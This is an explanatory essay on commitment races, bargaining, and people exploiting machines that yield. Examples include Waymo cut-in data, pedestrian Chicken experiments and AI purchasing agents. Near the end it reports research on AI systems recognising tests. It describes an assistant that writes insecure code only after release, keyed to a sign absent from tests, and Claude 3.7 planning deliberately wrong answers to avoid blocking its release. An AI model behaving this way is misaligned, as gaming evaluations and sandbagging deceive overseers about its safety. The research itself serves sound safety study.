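Some conflicts occur because one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose Row and Column dispute 10 units, and a fight would destroy one unit and give the winner the other nine. Row has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects 7.2 units from a fight and won't accept less. Column thinks the odds are even, so it expects 4.5. No division of the 10 units gives both sides what they expect from a fight. If Column knew the real odds, it would expect only 1.8, and both would prefer an 8-to-2 split to fighting.

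Row can't convince Column of its strength just by announcing it, because a weaker Row would say the same. Row might be able to prove its strength, but the proof could show Column where Row is vulnerable. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, therefore study agents that can disclose private information on condition that the other has made a suitable commitment. Row might reveal its strength only to a Column that has bound itself to accept a settlement based on that strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which these agents can reach, without a mediator, an outcome that can't be improved for both sides at once. They also show how programs could carry out the disclosure.

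This removes a cause of conflict that earlier work on programs that read each other had mostly ignored. But the agents have to choose among many efficient outcomes, so they can still race over which one they get. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* adds the practical objection that agents may be unwilling or unable to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, and that their ways of implementing commitments may be incompatible.

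### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't be relied on to make compatible demands, they might at least agree to make a clash less destructive. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement in 2022, and *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives a general definition for agents that act through programs. Let p be the pair of programs that the agents would originally have used, f(p) the pair they use after the change, and U the agents' payoffs. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if

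U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p

and some agent does strictly better for some p. Because this holds for every p, the agents don't have to agree on a fair division or know what the other was going to demand.

The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on these improvements in April 2026. One type it describes is a surrogate goal, which gives a threatener something less valuable to threaten. Suppose B threatens to destroy a power station worth 100 to A unless A pays 10, and A gives in 90% of the time. A loses 19 on average. Now suppose A commits to respond to threats against a worthless monument exactly as it would to threats against the station. If B threatens the monument instead, A still pays 90% of the time but loses only 9 on average. B collects as much as before, and will prefer to threaten the monument if it is cheaper to destroy.

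The other type is renegotiation. Each agent's program first makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and both programs can renegotiate, they propose less harmful outcomes and accept one if their proposals match. In the Center's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50%. The other demands 80% and would respond to the clash by setting off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, each still tries to take over, but neither uses the device.

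The guarantee covers only the demands the agents would have made anyway, and they may demand more if they expect a clash to do less harm. In the one-shot race, for example, suppose an agreement raised each player's payoff when both commit from −95 to 0. If they still committed one time in 98, both would gain slightly. But in the new equilibrium they commit one time in three, and their average payoff falls from 2.99 to 2.67.

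The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands from the other side. In the renegotiation example, the AIs demand 50% and 80% whether or not the other program can renegotiate. It is less clear what an agent should require of an opponent who knew in advance that renegotiation would be available. The 2024 paper gives conditions under which both agents would choose the same improvement, leaving each at least as well off as if it had conceded completely. The Center wants to learn how far those conditions can be relaxed.

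The Center also thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. It expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could accidentally rule these out. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval could stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if no humans were left to ask.

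### Would capable agents race at all?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. An agent that follows the refusal rule responds the same way no matter how early the opponent committed, so the opponent gains nothing by committing sooner.

Kokotajlo largely agrees about agents that deserve to be called rational, but points out that such agents are not consequentialists in the narrow sense. Under the textbook decision theories, an agent should make the best response to a commitment it can no longer change, and developers might build AI systems that follow those theories. Kokotajlo is still fairly optimistic, partly because bullying works poorly when many potential victims resist. In the one-shot race with C at 95, a player who always commits does worse than one who always deals fairly if more than one opponent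 in 99 refuses to give way to bullies but otherwise compromises.

Wei Dai is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and believes that others who worked on it got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky described what to do in a particular game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory. Perhaps the best agents can do is race as cleverly as possible, or mix racing with trade. In reply, Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic problem he can't resolve, and explained that he had been describing properties a solution would need.

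Soto argued in 2024 that updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, doesn't remove the need to hurry. If an updateless agent's starting beliefs make it confident that opponents will give way, its best policy is to be aggressive whatever it later learns, so two such agents will crash. DiGiovanni similarly argues that if both agents avoid being influenced by each other's demands, they are back to playing Chicken simultaneously, possibly with different beliefs about what the other will do.

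Soto also doubts that a shared refusal rule would emerge. An opponent could follow the same kind of rule with its own idea of fairness, and punish anyone whose idea was different. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents not to reward attempts to outdo them in this way, but Soto sees no reason why most of them would adopt that policy. Soto puts the chance that superintelligent systems would easily avoid commitment races below 50%. Natural selection might favour cautious agents, since those that stake everything on their early beliefs could be wiped out, but agents that always give way could also lose most of what they have.

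The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued instead that agents needn't rush, because they lose the chance to commit first only when they look at the other's commitment. Each can refuse to look, think for as long as it likes, settle on a moderate demand and only then find out what the other has done. A superintelligent system should be able to guess the other's demand well enough to make the two demands nearly compatible.

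Within days, the essay's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give way to any opponent that had committed without foreseeing the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged such an opponent to commit, and it avoids a pointless conflict. But if careful agents add the exception, the winners are those that made extreme commitments without considering how others would respond, so the race may return.

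The author still thought that the method might keep a small clash from growing into a disaster. In the essay's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the remaining 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each. But the damage grows quickly as the demands increase. Under the same rule, two agents that each insisted on 60% would keep only 20% each.

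## How people treat machines that are known to give way

Commitment races between AI systems are still hypothetical, but people already play a version of Chicken against machines that almost always give way. In several American cities, pedestrians and human drivers can usually count on self-driving taxis to brake rather than hit them.

### Crosswalk Chicken

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises a model in which a pedestrian wants to cross the road and a driver wants to keep going. Drivers rarely want to run anyone over, but pedestrians usually wait even when they have the right of way, because they would be badly hurt if the driver turned out to be drunk or distracted.

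Suppose a pedestrian would lose 20 seconds by waiting, and being hit would be as bad as losing 20 million seconds, or nearly eight months. Stepping out makes sense only if the chance of being hit is below one in a million. If one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, the pedestrian should wait. But a self-driving car is never drunk or distracted by a phone, and it follows the law. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians can cross in front of one "with impunity", provided it has enough room to brake.

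Millard-Ball observes that a good way to win at Chicken is to be a sociopath who would rather die than lose. Self-driving cars can't behave like that, so pedestrians can win just by stepping into the street. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes a line from the paper that compares the passenger's trip to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

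Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the three futures Millard-Ball considers. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Governments might hold pedestrians back with fences and fines. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a human driver has the advantage in crosswalk Chicken and gets through town faster.

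The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the forecast assumes pedestrians can tell which cars are self-driving. If all cars looked alike, the pedestrian in the example would have to wait until fewer than one car in 100 had a human driver. A few careless drivers would therefore deter pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars too.

Millard-Ball had not tested the theory himself. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* quotes him as saying he wanted to step in front of a self-driving car but always saw them too late.

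### Cutting in ahead of a Waymo

Millard-Ball also expected self-driving cars to cut in front of one another, since each could rely on the other to brake. Human drivers can cut in front of self-driving cars for the same reason. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for this behavior in recordings from the self-driving taxi company Waymo. Each recording tracks the vehicles around a Waymo car ten times a second for 9.1 seconds.

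A program searched 25,906 recordings from highways and main roads for moments when a human driver changed lanes and moved in close ahead of another vehicle. It measured the gap from the back of the car cutting in to the front of the vehicle behind at the moment the first car crossed into the lane.

| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
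| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 m to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The numbers of cut-ins don't show which kind of car people cut in on more often, because each recording has only one Waymo car and can have many others. The median gap is about 2 metres shorter ahead of Waymo cars, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the two groups overlap a great deal. If one picked a cut-in of each kind at random, the gap ahead of the Waymo car would be shorter about 57% of the time.

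The cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars happened at higher speeds, so Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. This left 291 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars and 1,007 ahead of human drivers, and the difference in gaps shrank only slightly.

#### Two explanations

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Some drivers may deliberately exploit the Waymo car, taking a gap they wouldn't risk with a human who might speed up to close it. Or drivers may have judged, perhaps without thinking about it, that they can cut in closer to a car that brakes smoothly and reliably and be just as safe, in which case they aren't taking advantage of it.

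Earlier studies of drivers behind self-driving cars fit the second explanation a little better. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) and Wen and colleagues (2022) both found that people follow an automated car more closely than a human-driven one. A follower gains little from the caution of the car in front, but can leave less room if that car is unlikely to brake suddenly.

Gaps under 5 m were rarer ahead of the Waymo car, which also counts against simple exploitation. If drivers believed they could take any gap they liked, such small gaps should have been more common. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo car's reliable braking keeps them from lasting. For this to affect the gap at the moment of entry, the car would have to start braking before the other driver crossed the line. Speed may also explain part of the shortage, since people tend to leave more room at higher speeds.

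Alhuraish and colleagues also cite a difference in speed as a sign of exploitation. Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo car were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins on human drivers. They take this to mean that drivers expect the Waymo car to make way. But a driver who is going faster than the car behind is pulling away from it and can safely accept a shorter gap. In 91% of the cut-ins on Waymo cars, the gap was not closing at the moment of entry. The check for similar speeds doesn't rule out this explanation, because it matched the speed of the car behind and not the difference in speed between the two cars.

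The study has other limitations, most of which Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge. The recordings come from particular American cities, including San Francisco and Phoenix. The human-driven cars in the comparison could be up to 75 m from the Waymo car, possibly in denser traffic. Waymo cars also leave more space in front of them, which may itself make short gaps easier to take. Finally, researchers cannot determine a driver's intentions from the path of a car.

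Which explanation is right affects what Waymo should do. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars plan for an extra 2 m of space next to other lanes. This does little harm if drivers are only relying on the cars' good brakes, but if they are exploiting the cars' caution, it gives them more to exploit. They also raise the possibility of making the cars slightly less predictable without making them worse at avoiding collisions.

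### A vehicle that sometimes holds its course

A robot that stops for everyone may never get anywhere in a crowd, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes a test of a vehicle that usually gives way to pedestrians but sometimes doesn't.

The vehicle used a model called Sequential Chicken, which splits an encounter into a series of short games. The model divides each player's path into squares, and on every turn the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to move one square or two. If they reach the crossing point together, both receive a penalty, measured in the seconds of delay they would accept to avoid it. Working backwards from the crossing point gives the equilibrium for every earlier position. As the players get closer, each becomes more likely to slow down, but neither is ever certain to. Once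 one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first.

People dislike it when a vehicle almost touches them, so a vehicle could deter them with frequent small discomforts instead of a tiny risk of injury.

Soni and Fox asked 27 volunteers to make 20 crossings each in front of a small vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion. The one person aboard held a switch that would stop the vehicle when released. The volunteers knew this, and that an emergency stop would count as their death and a failed crossing.

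Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested, meaning the pedestrian and the vehicle would have collided if neither had changed speed. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. As the model predicts, pedestrians were more likely to slow down the closer they came.

The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. This produced plenty of close contests but also pushed the results towards an even split, so the 57% is not an estimate of how often pedestrians would win on a real street. The volunteers also never faced a vehicle that always yielded, so the experiment can't show how much the vehicle gained by sometimes refusing to yield.

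The pedestrians behaved as if a clash were only about as bad as losing 3 seconds, while the figure in the vehicle's program was 100. Suppose, as a simplification, that giving way delays a pedestrian by one second. A pedestrian who treats a clash as 100 lost seconds will give way if the vehicle holds its course more than one time in 100, but one who treats it as 3 lost seconds will give way only if the vehicle does so more than one time in three. If the program's figure is too high, the vehicle will give way too often to deter pedestrians.

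Soni and Fox think the figure may be low because speeds were slow, the operator was present and the model counts a near miss as a clash. Three emergency stops support the explanation that the operator's presence mattered. The pedestrians involved all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the stop control. The vehicle's program could threaten to keep going, but the operator could not let it carry out the threat, and these pedestrians knew that.

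### Is it foresight or caution?

In the paradox of omniscience, a player loses because the opponent knows that the player will foresee the opponent's move and adapt to it. A pedestrian who steps in front of a self-driving car only needs the car to detect them in time and brake rather than hit them. Self-driving cars do forecast what people around them will do, but the car doesn't need to have foreseen the pedestrian's step. Good perception makes the car's caution dependable. A cautious car that often failed to detect people would be as dangerous to step in front of as a distracted driver.

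Soni and Fox's vehicle had some foresight but wasn't always cautious. It predicted the pedestrian's path as a straight line, worked out whether they would collide, and then chose its speed partly at random. Pedestrians could not rely on it to stop, and it went first in 43% of contested cases. This fits the idea that a machine is at a disadvantage when people know it will yield, although the experiment didn't vary the vehicle's foresight and caution separately.

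Laboratory games provide better evidence, because the machines that people exploit in them can't foresee anything. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people, but cooperated less with them than with people when this served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI agents.

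One of these games, the Trust game, shows that foresight isn't needed. The first player can end the game at once, with 30 points for each player, or trust the second player. The second player can then choose 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. By then the first player has already moved and can't react. So if people in the second role treat an AI partner worse than a human one, the AI's ability to predict them isn't the reason.

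The tendency to exploit cooperative machines is not universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma and compared them with 604 people in the United States from the earlier work. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. People who know that a machine will cooperate can exploit it, but whether they do also depends on how they feel about doing so.

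Many other experiments are consistent with the American results. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 studies with computerised players, which found that people behave more selfishly when some players are artificial, and try to exploit those players. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, senior author on the 2021 experiments, warns that if nobody lets self-driving cars into traffic, the cars will create traffic jams of their own.

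On this evidence, people probably take advantage of self-driving cars because they know the cars are cautious. The cars' ability to predict people contributes mainly by making that caution reliable. A direct test would compare equally cautious cars that differ in how well they predict people, but no such test appears to exist.

### More assertive cars

If caution is the problem, a company could make its cars less cautious, as Waymo has done. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco, where overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One regular passenger had been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. Waymo's cars will now cross a double yellow line to get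 round a stopped delivery truck.

A tie at a four-way stop is a game of Chicken, which the more assertive driver usually wins. Bindley told the public radio station KRWG (2025) that Waymo cars used to always let the other driver go, but are now more likely to go themselves if they arrive first. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes cars that start rolling when a pedestrian has nearly finished crossing. Waymo says it wants its cars to blend in and be more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*.

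These changes make the cars quicker, but they don't commit them to not giving way, as a player in Chicken does by throwing out the steering wheel. Waymo can't make that commitment because it has to keep its cars from hitting people. Rolling forward behind a pedestrian saves a second or two without contesting who goes first. Going first at a four-way stop does contest it, but a driver who is sure the Waymo car would still brake to avoid a crash can pull out anyway. The new behaviour can deter such a driver only by making them less sure that the car would brake.

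Reports of the effects are mostly anecdotal. The passenger who had been stuck told Bindley that she now takes Waymo cars downtown, where she used to avoid them. A pedestrian was startled when a car accelerated as soon as he passed in front of it. Nobody seems to have measured whether drivers and pedestrians give way to the cars more often than before. The cut-in study used recordings from a dataset that Waymo's researchers described in 2021, before the changes Bindley reports. Repeating the analysis with newer recordings would show whether people now leave the cars more room.

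The safety record doesn't settle the matter either, because Waymo's figures don't separate assertive driving from the more timid driving that came before. The company reported 100 million driverless miles and 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers have. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and the company recalled its software. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) links the recall to closed freeway lanes and to intersections where police direct traffic. In both situations the cars had trouble understanding instructions, which isn't obviously a problem of assertiveness.

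Being more selfish may not be the best remedy. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* examines agents based on large language models in games where people usually cooperate less with machines than with each other. This gap disappeared when the agents acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. A car can't negotiate with everyone it meets, but it could also act fairly by taking its own turn and letting other people take theirs.

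### Playing against an AI that is said to predict

A direct test of the paradox of omniscience would have people play Chicken against an AI that they believe can foresee their choice and will respond in its own interest. If the theory is right, players would go straight more often than they do against an ordinary opponent. Few experiments come close to this design, and none appears to match it.

*A Computer-Based Method for the Investigation of Human Behavior* describes a Chicken experiment in which each participant played 150 rounds against the same computer program. In each round, two cars approached each other on a screen for three seconds. Some participants were told they were playing a program, and the others believed they were playing the experimenter in the next room. This design can show whether people treat a computer differently from a person, but not whether they exploit an opponent's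 foresight.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports another experiment, which used number-guessing contests where players do well by anticipating what others will choose. People who expect a machine to be rational might exploit its foresight in Chicken, but the machine in these contests did not know the players' choices in advance.

The closest experiment uses Newcomb's problem. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, recruited 1,305 people for four studies. The main task followed the usual rules, with $1 in the first box and either $3 or nothing in the second. Participants were told that the predictor was an AI, but not how accurate it was. It made no real predictions.

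| | AI predictor | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 41% took one box | 26% took one box |
| Second study, no interaction | 45% | 15.3% |
| Second study, after interaction | 42% | 15.3% |

The interaction with the AI in the second study was an eight-question chat with a language model instructed to make people feel understood and predicted. The chat made no detectable difference, and the word "AI" was enough to produce the effect without it.

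People in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62%. With these payoffs, taking one box is the better choice under evidential decision theory only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. At 62%, taking one box is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, so their confidence in it doesn't explain why they chose differently. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers tend to treat their choice as tied to what they expect themselves to do. They found no sign that one-boxers understood AI less well, and people who knew more about AI were more likely to take one box.

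In a third study, participants read about everyday versions of the problem. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will interview elsewhere. Across the scenarios, people made the equivalent of the one-box choice 10.6% of the time with no predictor, 26.7% with an AI and 36.6% with a human expert, so the effect also occurs with human predictors.

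On the road, people take more from a machine because they know it will give way, while in these experiments they give up money to a machine they think can predict them. The two findings are compatible because Newcomb's predictor rewards people for restraint, whereas a predictor in Chicken rewards them for aggression. But the predictor people faced here had no interests of its own, so the experiments can't show whether people would notice and exploit a predictor that did.

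In the last study, people repeated the task for five rounds and saw the results after each. For half of them the AI always predicted one box, and for the other half it always predicted two. When it always predicted two, the second box was always empty, and fewer people chose it alone as the rounds went on, though 30.6% still did in the final round. When it always predicted one, the share taking one box stayed about the same, although taking both would have paid $4 instead of $3. Across the two groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adjusted their choices to match its predictions.

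## What the paradoxes imply for capable AI systems and people

People in the Newcomb experiments gave up money to an AI that couldn't foresee anything. The paradox of omniscience seems to give people a way to beat an AI that can foresee their choices. If the AI always makes its best response to what it foresees, a person only has to commit first and the AI will give way.

Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a manufacturer. A supplier can make a part for $40 that is worth $50 to the manufacturer, so there is $10 to share. Two ordinary negotiators might agree on $45. But this supplier signs an enforceable contract with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $20 if she sells the part for less than $49. The AI foresees that she won't go lower, so it pays $49 to gain $1 rather than nothing, and she gains $9.

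This works only if the supplier can commit herself to a choice and knows that the AI will predict it accurately and make its best response. The AI must not have committed itself earlier, and it must be unable to change the game or leave it.

### Foreseeing a commitment

The AI doesn't need foresight here, since the supplier could show it her contract. Foresight matters when people have nothing to show. It then helps those who can truly bind themselves and hurts those who are bluffing. If the supplier has privately decided to hold out for $49 and really will, a perfect predictor foresees this and pays. But without the contract, she would rather sell for $42 on the last day than not sell at all, so an AI that foresees this can wait and offer $42.

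Suppose the AI recognises a binding commitment with probability p, and otherwise takes it for a bluff and refuses. The supplier then averages $9p by committing, compared with a certain $5 if she asks for $45. She should commit if p exceeds 56%, the same threshold as in the number-writing game. In Chicken with a crash payoff of −95, the AI would have to be right 98% of the time for committing to be the better choice.

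An AI that has read years of someone's messages might predict their everyday choices that well. But commitments are rare, and people may make them just when their past behaviour is least informative. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found a similar problem when AI systems predicted each other. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne scored the actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

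A good record of prediction in crises without a deadline was a poor guide to what happened in crises with one. Without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by only 85 points on average. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in these crises and lost all four it played against the other models. In crises with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not acting on its threats and forecast a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which one of the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

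### Giving way

In a single purchase, the AI's best response is to pay $49. But if it buys from 1,000 suppliers and the others hear that it paid, they can sign similar contracts, and the manufacturer's gain falls from $5 to $1 per part. Refusing the first supplier costs $1 and protects up to $4 on each of the other 999 purchases, or $3,996 in total, so the best response over the whole series is to refuse. A widely used AI deals with far more people than a human negotiator does, so it has more reason to protect its reputation. But if every deal is confidential, refusing deters nobody, and the AI should pay.

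Payne's models gave way even less than this reasoning suggests. They had eight conciliatory options, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and never chose any, even when losing. The most accommodating action they took was to return to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A person who committed against such a system, expecting it to back down, would end up in a clash. The models were playing national leaders, though, and might be more flexible as purchasing agents.

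The supplier also has to know how the AI will respond. People can learn whether a common product gives way by trying it, as pedestrians have with self-driving taxis. They will find it harder to learn how well an AI predicts people, and its owner has good reason to keep quiet about that ability or to advertise the AI as stubborn. In the parts example, the supplier needs to be only 56% confident that the AI will pay, because the worst outcome is a lost sale. She would need much more confidence in a dispute where a clash would be disastrous.

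### Binding oneself first

The supplier's contract comes too late if the developer has already fixed the most the AI will pay. Suppose the limit is $41, nobody can change it during the negotiation, and the supplier knows this. Her best response is to sell for $41, so she gains $1 and the manufacturer gains $9. The developer can set this limit once for all copies of the agent, before any supplier knows there will be a negotiation, while each supplier has to arrange her own contract. If she signs it before learning of the limit, there is no sale.

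Software may also commit more credibly than people can. A developer can publish the agent's code so others can check that nothing in it allows a higher price. The agent doesn't become tired, frightened or embarrassed as the deadline approaches. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) that found nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control.

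But the manufacturer still controls the agent and can raise the limit with an update. A supplier who expects this will hold out, just as some pedestrians in Soni and Fox's experiment kept walking because they expected the operator to stop the vehicle. Published code also proves little unless she can verify that the agent is running it. And if the limit is only a written instruction to a language model, she may be able to persuade the model to ignore it.

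People can bind themselves by signing contracts that courts enforce, and they have property to forfeit if they break them. An AI usually has nothing of its own to lose, so its commitments are only as firm as its owner's. But few people would hire a lawyer to write a contract that gains them another $4 on a machine part. Companies and governments can bind themselves much more easily, so they would get most of any advantage humans have over AI.

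### Leaving the game

The AI may be able to buy the part elsewhere. Let q be the probability that it finds another seller who charges less than $49, and suppose it would have bought from the first supplier at $45 regardless. If she commits to $49, she makes an average of 9(1 − q) dollars, which is more than the $5 she would make at $45 only if q is below about 44%. A more capable AI can search more widely, redesign the product to avoid the part or, like Schelling's seller, pay the third party to release her from her contract. It could also announce that it will buy from the lowest of several sealed bids, and her contract would then prevent her from competing.

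Some AI systems can't choose whom they deal with. A self-driving taxi can't take another road once a pedestrian has stepped in front of it, and a system that handles applications for public benefits has to deal with every applicant. In practice, people's advantage over an AI may therefore come more from its restrictions than from its foresight. The advantage is greatest over systems that must deal with people and whose owners forbid them to cause harm, and least over a very capable AI that can choose its partners, the rules and when to commit.

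### When people predict the AI

In many dealings, the AI will be the player whose choices are predicted. Anyone with full access to an AI system can copy it, return it to an earlier state and run it again. A human supplier who had a copy of a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent could open 500 negotiations with it at different prices and record which prices it accepted. The manufacturer couldn't do the same to the supplier, because she would remember the earlier attempts.

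Even without such access, people may be able to work out how a model tends to choose. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had language models play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They varied the size of the stake and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. Behavior differed between models, but their choices were predictable from the stake and the types of player.

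Whether this predictability hurts or helps the manufacturer depends on the AI agent's rule. If the agent accepts any price that leaves the manufacturer a gain, a supplier who tests a copy will discover that she can charge almost $50. If it never pays more than $45, she will learn from testing that asking for more is pointless, which benefits the manufacturer. The agent could also choose its limit at random for each negotiation, in which case she would learn the odds from testing but not the limit she will face.

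Copying an AI agent also increases the harm a single mistake can do. A supplier who persuades one human buyer gains one customer, but an argument that persuades an AI agent may work on every copy of it until the developer notices.

### Tests that the AI may recognise

Developers test AI systems to predict how they will behave in real use. Like Alice's simulation of Bobble's AI, this works only if the system can't tell a test from the real thing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem with a simple model. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if it never writes insecure code in a test. Suppose the assistant is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developer didn't intend, and writing insecure code after release would serve those goals.

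| Assumption about the assistant | Chance of passing every test | Insecure outputs if released |
|---|---|---|
| It misbehaves at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 |
| It chooses its rate but can't recognise tests | 37% | 10 |
| It always recognises tests | 100% | 10,000 |

In the middle case, the assistant has to misbehave at the same rate p in tests and real tasks. If it gains nothing from secure code, it chooses p to maximise (1 − p)^1000 × p, the chance of passing multiplied by the rate of misbehaviour afterwards. The best rate is 1 in 1,001. The company commits to its release rule, and the assistant, as the follower, responds by behaving well almost all the time. If it valued a secure output at even 1/1,000 as much as an insecure one, its best rate would be zero. It would then pass every test and do no harm, although its goals would be no better than before.

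An AI coding assistant doesn't have to recognise tests reliably to defeat them. Suppose that one real task in 20 contains a sign that never appears in tests. If the assistant writes insecure code only when it sees the sign, it will pass any number of tests and still write insecure code about 500 times in 10,000 real tasks. Kovařík and colleagues show that the assistant may get caught if tests are more likely than real tasks to contain a telltale sign. It can then take the absence of a sign as evidence that a task is real, and misbehave during a test.

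Some models already suspect that they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in a biology test where a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then guessed that the real test was whether it would do this, and answered correctly. Tests can still be useful if a model is equally suspicious of real tasks, because its suspicion then doesn't help it tell the two apart. But Anthropic reports that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, voices such suspicions more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. This awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are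 weakening. Being able to rerun an AI gives people less of an advantage as the AI gets better at working out why they are running it.

### Steering a system that learns

An AI can become the follower by learning from experience, without predicting anyone. Suppose a person and an AI play the earlier commitment game repeatedly, with the AI as Row and its payoff listed first.

| | Person plays Left | Person plays Right |
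|---|---|---|
| **AI plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **AI plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The AI keeps a running total of what each of its actions would have earned, and nearly always plays the one with the higher total. After 100 rounds in which the person plays Left, the totals are 0 for Up and 200 for Down. The person then switches permanently to Right. Up now gains 1 per round and Down gains nothing, so Up takes 200 rounds to catch up. During that time the person gets 0 per round instead of 1. Then the AI switches to Up, and the person gets 2 per round for the rest of the game. The person recovers the loss after another 200 rounds. The AI's payoff has fallen from 2 per round to 1.

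Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove a general result of this kind in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. A no-regret learner is a program that, in the long run, averages about as much as it would have by playing its best single action throughout. If each of the learner's actions is sometimes worth playing, the opponent can get as close as it likes to the average payoff of a leader who may choose at random. In this game the person can approach 2⅓ per round while the AI averages about two thirds, as happened when Row could foresee only Column's probabilities. The AI has learned well by the no-regret standard, because playing either action throughout would not have earned it more.

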